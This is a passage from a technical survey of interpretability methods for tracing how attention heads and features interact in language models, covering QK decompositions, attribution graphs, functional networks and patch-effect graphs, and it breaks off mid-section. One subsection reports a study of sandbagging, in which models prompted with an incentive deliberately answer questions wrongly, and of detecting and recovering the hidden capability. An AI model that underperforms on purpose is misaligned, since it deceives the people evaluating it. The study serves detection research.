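The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either input while the other stays fixed. With the key input fixed, the edges from A and B have weights 6 and 1. With the query input fixed, the edges from C and the embedding have weights 9 and −2. But adding weights from the two sides doesn't give their combined effect. Removing A lowers the score by 6 and removing C lowers it by 9, but removing both lowers it by 9 rather than 15, because the sum counts the term of 6 that A and C produce jointly twice.

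A component can contribute a lot to an attention score without affecting where the head attends, because the softmax makes the attention to each token depend on the scores of all the others. Suppose a head attends over two tokens with scores of 7 and 5, and an earlier component A contributes 6 to the first score. Ignoring the usual scaling, the first token gets 88% of the attention. If A contributes nothing to the second score, removing A cuts the first token's share to 2%. If A also adds 6 to the second score, removing it leaves the share at 88%.

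### The few directions behind a score

Nearly every earlier head writes at least a little into the subspaces that a later head reads, so a graph of all contributions is crowded. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, reduced the clutter by splitting each score by direction before splitting it by sender. A singular value decomposition of a head's QK matrix gives up to 64 query directions uₖ in GPT-2 small, each paired with a key direction vₖ and a gain σₖ. The score between positions i and j is then

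score = Σ (uₖᵀxᵢ) σₖ (vₖᵀxⱼ)

A term is large only if the query input is strong along uₖ and the key input is strong along vₖ. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms were 9, 4, 2, 1, −1 and −3, they would discard the last four, which sum to −1, and keep 9 and 4. The kept terms sum to 13, close to the full score of 12.

Usually 20 terms or fewer remain, and often only two or three. The same was true of ordinary text unrelated to the IOI task. The number varies with what the head does. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly uses a single pair of directions, while inhibition head 8.6 uses about six. Head 3.0, which looks for identical tokens, uses many, as expected for a head that has to compare whole tokens.

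If an earlier head writes o at the query position, the weight of its edge is

Σ √σₖ uₖᵀo

summed over the kept directions. For the key position, vₖ replaces uₖ. Franco and Crovella also rescale o by the normalisation factor that the later head applies at that position. The square root divides each gain equally between the two sides, so this weight is an estimate and not the sender's exact share of the score. The exact share would use the full gain and multiply each term by vₖᵀxⱼ, the strength of the key input in that direction. Two senders can have equal weights even if the key input matches what one of them writes much better.

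### The resulting IOI graph

Franco and Crovella traced 256 IOI prompts through GPT-2 small:

1. Start at name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, wherever one of them puts more than half its attention on a single token. Skip the first token of the prompt, where heads tend to put their attention when they have nothing to move.
2. Compute the edge weights from all earlier heads and keep the smallest set of heads that supplies 70% of the total.
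3. Repeat the procedure for each of those heads that also puts more than half its attention on one token.

The graph contained 21 heads when limited to its most frequent edges. The published circuit has 16 heads that a trace from these starting points could reach, and the graph included 11 of them. The trace also found head 2.8, which is not in the published circuit. This head attends to the verb and feeds heads 4.11 and 8.6, and cutting its outgoing edges affected the model's answers. When Franco and Crovella used whole vectors instead of selected directions, the graph missed most of the published heads.

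The graph has no edges through values, so it omits any head that affects later heads only by supplying what they copy, without changing where they attend. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, heads that detect repeated tokens act on the inhibition heads through values.

To test the edges, Franco and Crovella subtracted a sender's signal in the kept directions, or added it a second time. A local intervention changed only the input of one later head, while a global intervention changed the sender's output for every later component. The changes were tiny, and a local intervention usually left the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors above 0.999.

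Almost every edge tested had the expected effect, with subtraction lowering the logit difference and addition raising it. Edges with larger weights generally had larger effects. The control used the same changes along randomly chosen directions from outside the kept set.

Head 9.6 was an exception. Subtracting its incoming signals locally lowered its attention score, as the edge weights predicted, but raised the logit difference. Subtracting the same signals globally lowered the logit difference. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the edges into 9.6 that more attention by this head helps the model choose the right name.

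Local and global results also differed for early heads 0.9 and 0.11. Removing all their traced signals globally did substantial damage, and removing both heads' signals did more damage than removing only one head's. Removing the signals only at the receivers in the graph did much less damage. Franco and Crovella attribute the difference to redundant paths.

### Competition between tokens

The 2024 method explains a token's score but not how that score compares with the others. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, instead looked for the smallest set of senders and directions without which the head would not have attended to the token. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the "relative attention" of a token as its score minus the average score of all other available tokens. Subtracting the average removes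 any contribution that raises every score equally. The measure is linear in the scores, so it still splits exactly into one term per sender.

An average approximates the softmax poorly when the competitors' scores differ widely. Suppose a token has a score of 4, one competitor has 6 and eight others have −10. The token's relative attention, which is its score minus the competitors' average, is 12.2, but it gets only about 12% of the attention. A sender that lowered the eight weak competitors' scores further would raise the relative attention and seem important, but would hardly change the attention weights.

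*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the linear measure had added spurious components. Its revised method, ACC++, treats each combination of a sender and a singular direction as a separate candidate. It uses integrated gradients to rank the candidates by their effect on the actual attention weight, then removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removals happen only in the formula for the head's attention, so the model still runs only once.

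The average IOI graph for GPT-2 small shrank from 639 edges to 154, and the one for Gemma-2 2B from 7,086 to 215. Both the candidates and the measure changed, so these totals don't show how much of the reduction came from using the true softmax.

ACC++ also works in models with rotary position embeddings. The positions in a given prompt are known, so Franco and colleagues apply the rotations to the input vectors and leave the QK matrix fixed.

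Since each prompt gets its own graph, graphs can be compared across prompts. The graphs for GPT-2 small fell into two clusters, depending on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Head 9.9 appeared in both clusters but received very different signals in the two. In Pythia-160M, the graphs clustered by the wording of the sentence instead. A graph averaged over all prompts would hide these differences.

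### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace the information that attention heads move and treat the attention weights as fixed. The nodes in their graph are the residual stream states at each layer and position. The edges between these states are attention heads, MLPs, and the residual connections that carry a state forward unchanged. With the attention weights fixed, a head's output is a sum of one vector per source token, so every state is the sum of the vectors from its incoming edges.

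The importance of an edge depends on how close its vector z is to the full sum y:

proximity = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the total for all incoming edges gives shares that sum to one. For example, suppose (3, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 1) add up to (4, 2), whose norm is 6:

| Incoming vector | Distance from the sum | Proximity | Importance |
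|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| (−1, 1) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The third vector has zero importance, although the sum would be (5, 1) without it. A component that erases part of an earlier output would also score zero, because its vector points away from what remains. Proximity therefore gives higher scores to components that resemble the sum and can miss those that subtract from it.

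The search starts at the final state of the position that makes the prediction. It keeps each incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold, then does the same for the states those edges come from. The threshold was 0.03 or 0.04 in the experiments on GPT-2 small. MLP edges tend to exceed it more easily than head edges, partly because each MLP counts as one edge while the attention layer's output is divided among many.

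On IOI, the routes contained most of the heads from the published circuit, along with several others that were active on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita then compared these routes with the routes for sentences containing three different names. The comparison removed the general heads, because they mattered equally in both cases, and also removed heads that attend to the previous token. The method can draw a graph without a corrupted prompt, but showing which edges are specific to the task requires a comparison like this one.

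For the Greater-Than task, Ferrando and Voita compared the original prompts with prompts whose starting year ended in 01 and found nearly the same important heads. The task-specific heads became less important when the year ended in 00. Ferrando and Voita argue that 01 still requires comparing numbers, since 00 would be a wrong answer. They also argue that patching results are fragile because they depend on which prompts are chosen for comparison.

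The difference may also arise because importance measures how much of a state comes from a head, whereas patching tests whether the content of the head's output matters. A head could supply the same share of a state for "1701" and "1741" while writing different information about which endings are valid. Its importance would not change, but patching could have a large effect.

Because the method does not need prompt pairs, it can cover ordinary text. In Llama 2-7B, Ferrando and Voita found that previous-token heads and heads that join the pieces of a split word were among the most important in their layers. Some heads that mattered little on general text were important for arithmetic, code or non-English text.

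### Attribution graphs over learned features

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, uses learned features as nodes. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the model's MLPs with only a few features active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and later ones. The resulting "attribution graph" covers one prompt. Its edges are the direct effects of features, input tokens and error nodes on other features and output logits, as described in the documentation for the open-source tool *circuit-tracer*.

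An error node stands for the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it. Suppose a feature's input is 10, of which 6 comes from one earlier feature, 1 from several others combined and 3 from error nodes. The edges sum to exactly 10 only because error nodes supply the last 3, and the graph doesn't show what that 30% represents.

One feature's effect on another is linear only if the attention weights and normalisation factors stay fixed at the values they had on the prompt. Information from a feature on one token can then reach a later token through the fixed attention weights, possibly through several heads in turn, and the edge adds up all these routes. Fixing these values makes the calculation manageable, but the graph doesn't show which heads carried the information or why they attended to the tokens they did.

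On some prompts, how the model chooses which tokens to attend to is the most important part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from features for "Sally" on the earlier token to the output "Sally". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this edge shows that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that name.

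### QK attributions

Kamath and colleagues explain the attention by multiplying out the score, as in the example with heads A to C, but with features as the sources. Sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream express the query input and the key input each as a sum of features, a bias and an error term. Each product of a query-side term and a key-side term is a QK attribution, and these attributions add up to the score.

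In the "Sally" example, the attributions suggested that the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. For "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches contributed to the attention on "Sue". "Mary" on the query side matched a feature for "token after Mary" on the key side, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched on both sides. The cross terms were weak. Separate totals for each feature would not have shown which query features matched which key features.

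To find out which heads an edge passes through, Kamath and colleagues also had to change the graph. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore place features in the residual stream after every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. For a source feature with activation aₛ and direction vₛ, and a target feature with aₜ and vₜ, the part of the edge that head h carries is

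aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ O V vₛ) × attention weight

where O and V are the head's output and value matrices. They call this the head loading. It shows which heads to examine with QK attributions. The rest of the edge runs through the MLP and the residual connection. Since this version keeps the original MLPs, which are not linear, its edges through them are gradient estimates that may hold only near the prompt.

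A question about bananas shows why the heads matter. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, broadly similar features on the "banana" token fed the features that led to the answer, so the edges alone did not explain the different answers. Different heads carried the edges in each case. The match between "banana" and "yellow" raised the attention scores of one set of heads and lowered those of the other, while asking about "red" had the opposite effect. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the query inputs of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

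QK attributions still explain individual attention scores but not how those scores compete for a head's attention. Kamath and colleagues compute both positive and negative terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the negative terms that keep a head from attending elsewhere.

### Whether these edges are causal

Exact contributions are causal in a narrow sense. Deleting a sender's term from an attention score, with everything else fixed, changes the score by exactly that term. In the real model, deleting the sender's output would also change the normalisation factor. Suppose normalisation divides a vector by its length, the sender writes (3, 0) and all other components together write (0, 4). The normalised vector is (0.6, 0.8). A receiver that reads only the second coordinate gets 0.8, and the sender contributes zero to this. Without the sender, the receiver would get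 1, because the vector's length would fall from 5 to 4.

This error is usually small, as the patching results from Chinchilla suggested. Frozen attention weights are a more serious limitation. If a feature mainly serves to attract a later head's attention, its edges in an attribution graph with frozen weights can be close to zero, even though removing the feature would change where the head attends.

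Contributions also implicitly compare a sender's output with zero, so they include any constant part of that output, such as the 10 in the earlier example of a head that writes 9 or 11. Subtracting the contributions on a corrupted prompt would remove the constant, but the method would then depend on the choice of prompts again.

This method treats redundant signals more fairly than ACDC does, since heads P and Q from the earlier example would each get an edge for what they sent. Ferrando and Voita also note that the method involves no intervention for later heads to compensate for. The disadvantage is that these edges don't show whether the model would still give the right answer without P.

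Learned features add the risk that the replacement network reaches the same output as the real MLPs in a different way. Researchers can use *circuit-tracer* to check for this by changing a feature in the original model and comparing the result with the graph's prediction. Error nodes are harder to deal with. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that Haiku attends to the right option because of "correct answer" features at that option. They could not determine how the model computes those features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes attribution graphs as only partially revealing the steps behind an output.

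## Edges from similar activations

An edge can also indicate that two heads' activations vary together across prompts. Researchers call a graph of such edges a functional network, a term from neuroscience. Building one requires only recorded activations, with no interventions, gradients or analysis of weights.

### From recordings to a graph

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on several hundred prompts and record one activation vector per prompt for every head.
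2. Score every pair of heads by how closely their vectors vary together across the prompts.
3. Keep the highest-scoring pairs as edges, often the top 25%.
4. Divide the graph into communities, which are groups of heads with more edges among themselves than to other heads.

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so keeping the top 25% would give 2,574 edges.

The meaning of an edge depends on which activation is recorded. *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) uses each head's queries, which help determine the tokens it attends to, averaged over the tokens of the model's own answer. An edge in this graph means that two heads' queries change in related ways from question to question. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad et al., 2026) uses the weighted average of values that each head computes at the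 last token before the answer. Its edges therefore concern the information heads take from the tokens they attend to, and two heads could have an edge in one graph but not in the other.

### Scoring a pair of heads

For each prompt, a head produces a vector of perhaps 128 numbers. The fifth number in one head has no particular relation to the fifth in another, so correlating the two vectors position by position is not enough to compare the heads. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) deals with this in two stages.

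Let X contain one head's activations, with a row for each prompt, and let Y contain the other's. The researcher subtracts each column's mean, uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which each head's activations vary most, and keeps enough of them to cover, say, 99% of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis then finds the weighted sum of X's directions and the weighted sum of Y's that correlate most strongly across prompts, with correlation ρ₁. The next pair of sums, which must be uncorrelated with the first, gives ρ₂, and so on. The SVCCA score is the mean of these canonical correlations.

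Both studies replace the mean with a sum that favours strong correlations. Huang and colleagues add up the Fisher z-transforms, atanh(ρ). Niyigaba and colleagues use the formula for the mutual information between Gaussian variables:

S = −½ Σ log(1 − ρᵣ²)

If the activations are jointly Gaussian, S estimates how much information one head's activation gives about the other's. Otherwise it is just a measure of how strongly they vary together. With three canonical correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the terms are 0.83, 0.14 and 0.005, so S is 0.98. A pair with the same mean but no strong correlation scores much lower:

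| Canonical correlations | SVCCA mean | Sum of Fisher z | Gaussian mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.12 | 0.98 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.43 |

A sum also grows with the number of directions, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and canonical correlation analysis finds correlations even in noise. If each of two heads kept 64 directions over 400 prompts and their activations were independent noise, the highest canonical correlation would still be around 0.73. Heads may therefore get more edges simply because their activations spread over many directions.

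Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common alternative:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars again stand for the Frobenius norm. CKA is high when prompts that produce similar activations in one head also do so in the other. Unlike SVCCA, it gives more weight to directions with more variance. Suppose two heads each vary along two directions, with variances of 9 and 1. They share one direction exactly, and their other directions are unrelated. CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99, if they share the direction with variance 9, and 1/82, or about 0.01, if they share the one with variance 1. The SVCCA mean is 0.5 in both cases.

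### Where similarity comes from

All these scores are symmetric, so the edges have no direction. If edges joined only heads in different layers, the layer order would at least show which head comes first, but functional networks usually include pairs of heads in the same layer. GPT-2 small has 792 such pairs.

A shared input can create an edge between heads that don't affect each other, as with the name movers 9.6 and 9.9. If two heads each correlate at 0.8 with the output of some earlier component and are otherwise unrelated, they correlate with each other at 0.64. Every head in a layer computes its queries from the same input, the residual stream vector, and the next layer reads nearly the same vector. Queries from nearby heads should therefore be highly similar whether or not the heads do related work.

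*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) uses linear regression to predict one head's keys from another's, and takes the share of variance explained as the edge weight. About 46% of the edges spanned distant layers, but these were consistently weaker than the edges between nearby layers.

The researcher also decides how many edges there are. A fixed density of 25% gives the same number of edges for any model with the same number of heads, even an untrained one, whereas the rule in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* limits the expected share of false edges. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) graphs individual activation units and keeps the 20 strongest correlations of each, so every unit has edges. It also records whether each correlation is positive or negative, which canonical correlations don't show.

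### Small-world networks and reasoning

In a small-world network, a node's neighbours tend to be neighbours of one another, yet a short path connects almost any two nodes. Some neuroscientists have linked stronger small-world organisation in the brain to higher intelligence, and Huang and colleagues looked for a similar relationship in language models. They measured it with the small-world index:

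SWI = (C / C_rand) × (E / E_rand)

C is the average clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among a head's neighbours that are joined by an edge. E is the global efficiency, the average of one divided by the shortest distance between two heads. The other two values come from random graphs in which every head keeps its number of edges. At a density of 25%, nearly all pairs in a large random graph are within two steps, so E cannot be much higher than E_rand. An index well above 1 must therefore come mostly from clustering.

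Huang and colleagues built the graphs from 400 abstract rule puzzles in a benchmark called DRE-Bench and compared the index with the model's average loss per token on correct answers. The table gives their results for the harder of two levels:

| Model | Loss | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.241 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.281 | 1.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.299 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.340 | 1.27 |
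| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.341 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.580 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-6.9B after 4,000 steps | 0.826 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-6.9B after 65,000 steps | 0.641 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-6.9B after 143,000 steps | 0.375 | 1.19 |

The six finished models rank in the same order by loss, by size, and by the index at both levels, so comparing them can't separate reasoning ability from size. Size can't explain the trend across Pythia-6.9B's checkpoints, but many properties of a model change steadily during training, and any of them would correlate with loss. The index was below 1 at six of the seven checkpoints, which by the study's own definition makes those graphs less small-world than random ones. The result is therefore better described as a rise in the index than as a small-world network.

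Comparing models is also difficult because the queries come from the answers that each model generated, so a better model's graph reflects different text as well as different heads.

### Core and bridge scores

Huang and colleagues then asked which heads matter most within these graphs. A head's core score is the share of its total edge weight that stays inside its own community. Its bridge score is

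bridge = 1 − Σ (share of weight going to community k)²

For example, a head that sends 60% of its weight to its own community and 20% to each of two others has a core score of 0.6 and a bridge score of 1 − 0.36 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.56. A head that sends 90% to its own community and 10% to one other has a core score of 0.9 and a bridge score of 0.18.

They estimated each head's importance from the gradient of the loss with respect to the size of the head's output. In Llama-3.2-3B, 89.3% of the most important quarter of heads had bridge scores below the median for all heads, compared with 36.9% of the other heads. Core scores were above the median for 49.4% of the most important quarter and 23.8% of the rest.

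Together, the core figures put only about 30% of heads above the median, which can happen only if many heads have exactly the median score. Taken literally, the formulas also give a head without edges a core score of 0 and a bridge score of 1, as if it linked every community. Part of the difference in bridge scores may therefore come from some heads having no edges.

To test whether the scores identify useful heads, Huang and colleagues used them to decide where to prune, that is, where to set weights to zero. Their method removes fewer weights from heads with high core and low bridge scores, and from layers that contain many such heads. Across six models, it gave lower perplexity, meaning better predictions of ordinary text, than two other ways of distributing the pruning. The largest improvement, 20%, was in Qwen3-8B with 70% of the weights removed. The table gives the perplexities for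 that model with two standard pruning methods:

| Distribution of pruning | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 30.05 | 71.10 |
| Better of the two competing methods | 25.13 | 57.31 |
| Head scores only | 40.07 | 97.55 |
| Layer scores only | 30.31 | 58.29 |
| Head and layer scores | 20.10 | 52.56 |

The combination works best, but the head scores alone did much worse than uniform pruning. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, which is about heads. The layer scores also determine how much to prune from the MLPs, which are not in the graph. The pruning method may be useful, but its success is weak evidence that individual heads matter because of their place in the network.

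### Graphs of models that underperform on purpose

Because similarity depends on the prompts, the same model can have different graphs under different instructions. Niyigaba and colleagues used this to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They gave four models the same 400 general-knowledge questions twice, once with a prompt to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer incorrectly. The weights stayed the same, so any difference between each model's two graphs came from the prompt.

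They found the communities from honest answers to a separate set of questions. Because the 25% threshold left between 3% and 9% of heads without edges, they joined each head to its most similar neighbours for this step. They then kept the communities fixed and used the 25% graphs to count how many of all possible edges each head had within its own community.

This within-community connectivity fell under sandbagging in all 16 combinations of four models and four community-detection methods, by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. In Mistral-24B, for example, it fell from 7.0% to 5.9% with one method. Since both graphs have the same density, the share of edges inside communities fell from 28% to 24%, and the number of edges between communities must have risen by the same amount as the number inside fell. The count can't show whether similarity weakened within communities or strengthened between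 them.

Rewording the honest prompt changed connectivity by at most 0.24 points, less than the smallest drop under sandbagging. Niyigaba and colleagues also tried five other prompts on Mistral-24B and Qwen3-32B, including instructions to answer at random or refuse, and connectivity changed by between −0.18 and +0.21 points. These controls make it unlikely that just any change of prompt would have the same effect as sandbagging. However, they did not test a prompt with an instruction to answer wrongly but no reason to hide the right answer. The graphs may therefore reflect the process of choosing a wrong option, which need not involve any strategy.

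The result did not depend on the similarity measure. Connectivity fell in all four models with each of three measures (the original, a rank-based version, and linear CKA), and always by more than it changed under the reworded prompt. To test the threshold, Niyigaba and colleagues varied the density from 15% to 35% and ranked the heads at each density by how much connectivity they lost. These rankings correlated at 0.84 to 0.97 with the ranking at 25%. Changing the number of neighbours used to find communities gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.98.

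They report that intervening on heads chosen from these graphs can recover much of the hidden performance. They also say that their methods don't establish a causal relationship between the graphs and sandbagging.

### Synergy, components and modules

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) builds its network from a simpler record of each head, using only the length of the head's output vector at each of 100 generated tokens. It then splits the information that two heads carry into redundant information, which either head provides alone, and synergistic information, which requires both. For example, if a result depends on whether two switches are in different positions, the information about it is synergistic, because the position of one switch alone reveals nothing about the result.

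They used the amounts of synergy and redundancy as edge weights in two separate networks. The synergy network had shorter paths, while the redundancy network had clearer communities. Synergy was highest in the middle layers, a pattern that was absent early in Pythia-1B's training and developed later. Removing the most synergistic heads changed the models' output more than removing heads in random order. Since those heads are concentrated in the middle layers, random heads from the same layers would have been a better control. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a similar concentration in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B using the same kind of scores. Because these scores use the length of each head's output but not its direction, two heads that write opposite vectors at the same moments would look alike.

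Earlier work grouped neurons without scoring pairs. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) applied independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for analyzing brain scans, to MLP outputs. ICA treats the recorded signals as mixtures of independent sources, and each source defines a set of neurons. Masking certain sets, usually less than 2% of the neurons, greatly impaired the models. But the sets recurred less reliably in larger models. Sets from individual texts matched ten general templates 2,716 times in GPT-2 but only 19 times in ChatGLM3-6B.

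*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) connects larger modules through the skills and datasets they are important for, as measured by pruning. The modules formed communities with distinct mixes of skills, but fine-tuning the community associated with a skill did not clearly improve accuracy more than fine-tuning random modules.

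### Ablating the heads that a network selects

As with the weight-based communities, ablation can show that the heads in a community matter, but it can't confirm the edges between them. Two heads that never interact may both be necessary for a task.

Ablation is still a useful check, because some communities fail it. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) measured how focused each head was by the largest attention weight it gave to any token, and counted the head as "on" for the half of the prompts where it was most focused. Xu then fitted an Ising model by predicting each head's state from the states of all the others, and used the coefficients as edge weights.

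An edge in this graph represents the dependence left between two heads after accounting for the other heads. Of the methods in this line of work, this is the closest to partial correlation, which studies of head activations don't seem to use. Accounting for other heads removes a shared influence only if the recordings capture it, and Xu's recordings leave out the MLPs and the embedding.

Xu then ablated one community in each of five tests and compared the damage with five random sets of the same size:

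| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

Xu counts the first four as passes, although the second only weakly. In the fourth, the loss barely changed, but the correct token's logit fell by 3.0. The passes are weaker evidence than they seem. OLMo answered only 1% of the synthetic prompts correctly before the ablation, so its accuracy could hardly fall. In the two natural-text tests, the communities lay entirely in the first few layers, while the random heads apparently came from the whole model, so those comparisons may partly show that early heads matter more than others.

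The failure in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, is more informative. Xu grouped the prompts by this routing. In one group, the clusters of heads matched known head types much better than clusters from random groups of prompts did. But removing the selected community of heads improved the model's predictions, and improved them even more on prompts outside the group. Heads can therefore have a statistically reliable pattern of shared activity without helping with the task.

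One way to avoid such communities is to connect components that matter for the same predictions, as correlating patch effects also does. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used gradients to find the most influential MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on each of ten million prompts. They connected two neurons if the number of prompts on which both were influential was at least eight standard deviations above the number expected by chance. For two neurons that are each influential on 1% of the prompts, about 1,000 shared prompts are expected by chance, and the threshold is about 1,250.

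One of the resulting communities helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On random prompts ending in "an", removing six of its neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the normal predictions. Removing every other MLP neuron in the same six layers, except four that are influential on most kinds of text, gave only 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so they seem to support the same choice redundantly. They can form a community without passing any signal to one another.

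## Correlation, partial correlation and direct influence on the same patching data

A graph of similar activations can join components that have no effect on the model's answer. Graphs of similar patch effects avoid part of this problem, because a patch effect is large only if changing the component changes the answer. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, define three edge rules on patch-effect data: co-influence, partial correlation and direct influence. They build graphs of GPT-2 small with the first two. Direct influence requires paired patching, which they use only to check selected edges.

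### Three rules over patch effects

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri restore one node at a time in the corrupted run and record how much the logit of the correct answer rises. This rise is E(u) for node u, and E(u,v) when they restore nodes u and v in the same run.

Their definitions allow residual-stream states, attention layers and MLPs as nodes, each at one token position. The experiments use only residual-stream states, so no edge joins two attention heads. The main experiments use 120 of these states in GPT-2 small, which is consistent with 12 layers and 10 positions.

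For a given set of prompts, the weight of the edge from u to v is one of the following:

- Co-influence: the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between E(u) and E(v) across the prompts.
- Partial correlation: the correlation left between E(u) and E(v) after removing the linear influence of all the other nodes' effects.
- Direct influence: the average of E(u,v) − E(u) over the prompts.

Nodes are ordered by layer and then by token position, and an edge may run from u to v only if u comes before v. For each node, the procedure keeps the five outgoing edges with the largest absolute weights. With 120 nodes, this always gives 585 edges out of 7,140 allowed pairs, even if all the weights are noise.

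The ordering also allows edges between states where the first cannot affect the second in GPT-2. These include edges within a layer and edges from a later token to an earlier one, such as from position 8 in layer 3 to position 2 in layer 4. With 12 layers and ten positions, only 3,630 of the 7,140 allowed pairs (51%) have a path from u to v in the model. Co-influence and partial correlation are symmetric, so the ordering alone determines the direction of their edges.

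### Why two patch effects correlate

Suppose nodes u and x lie on separate routes to the output. Restoring u always recovers 60% of the gap between the clean and corrupted logits, and restoring x always recovers 30%. If the gap is 1 on some prompts and 5 on others, both effects are proportional to it, so the co-influence of u and x is 1 even though neither node affects the other.

A real connection can have the same result if v mostly carries forward what u contains, because restoring either one will then have a similar effect on every prompt. This is probably common for states at the same position in neighbouring layers, since the residual stream copies each state forward and adds to it.

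Co-influence also depends on variation between prompts. If E(u) were 1.1 and E(v) were 1.0 on every prompt, the correlation would be undefined, even if u strongly influenced v.

### Partial correlation from the inverse covariance matrix

Partial correlation is meant to remove shared influences such as the size of the gap. *An Efficient and Reliable Statistical Method for Estimating Functional Connectivity* explains the calculation for a brain network with three nodes. One predicts node 1 and node 2 separately from node 3 by linear regression, then correlates the two sets of prediction errors. In a larger network, the predictions use all the remaining nodes.

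Inverting one matrix gives the same result for every pair at once. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the nodes' patch effects and Ω its inverse. Then

partial correlation of u and v = −Ωᵤᵥ / √(Ωᵤᵤ Ωᵥᵥ)

Two small linear systems show what this does. Every source of random variation in them has variance 1.

In the first, x and y share a cause, z, which varies on its own. Each is z plus its own separate noise. Both x and y have variance 2, and their covariance is 1.

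In the second, x and y vary independently and have a shared effect, z = x + y + noise.

| System | Correlation of x and y | Ω for x with y | Ω for x with x, and y with y | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared effect | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |

Partial correlation removes the false edge in the first system but creates one in the second. The value is negative because z is roughly the sum of x and y, so for any given z, a higher x implies a lower y.

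Marrelec and Benali (2009), in *A Theoretical Investigation of the Relationship between Structural Equation Modeling and Partial Correlation*, derived the general rule for linear systems with independent noise. If kₐᵦ is the strength with which b affects a, and Vₐ is the variance of a's own noise, then

Ωₓᵧ = −kₓᵧ/Vₓ − kᵧₓ/Vᵧ + Σ k_zₓ k_zᵧ / V_z

where the sum runs over all other nodes z. The structure of the system guarantees a partial correlation of zero only if neither node affects the other and they have no shared effect.

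A real connection can also disappear when effects happen to cancel. Suppose x affects y, and both affect z, all with strength 1 and noise of variance 1. The formula gives −1 + 1 = 0, so x and y have no partial correlation even though x affects y directly. Marrelec and Benali consider an exact cancellation unlikely, but an incomplete one would still weaken the edge.

They propose using partial correlations to test an existing diagram. On recordings from five brain regions, two of the four zero partial correlations predicted by one wiring diagram were implausible, while all three predicted by another were consistent with the data. The second diagram had an advantage because software had fitted it to the same recordings.

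Another problem is that the theory describes quantities that influence one another, such as activity in brain regions, but the patch effects E(u) and E(v) come from separate runs of the model, so neither causes the other. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri describe partial correlation as removing shared upstream causes, but in their data it removes any variation between prompts that other nodes' effects can predict. That variation may include the size of the gap, which is useful to remove, but it needn't correspond to a component that feeds both u and v.

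### Fewer prompts than nodes

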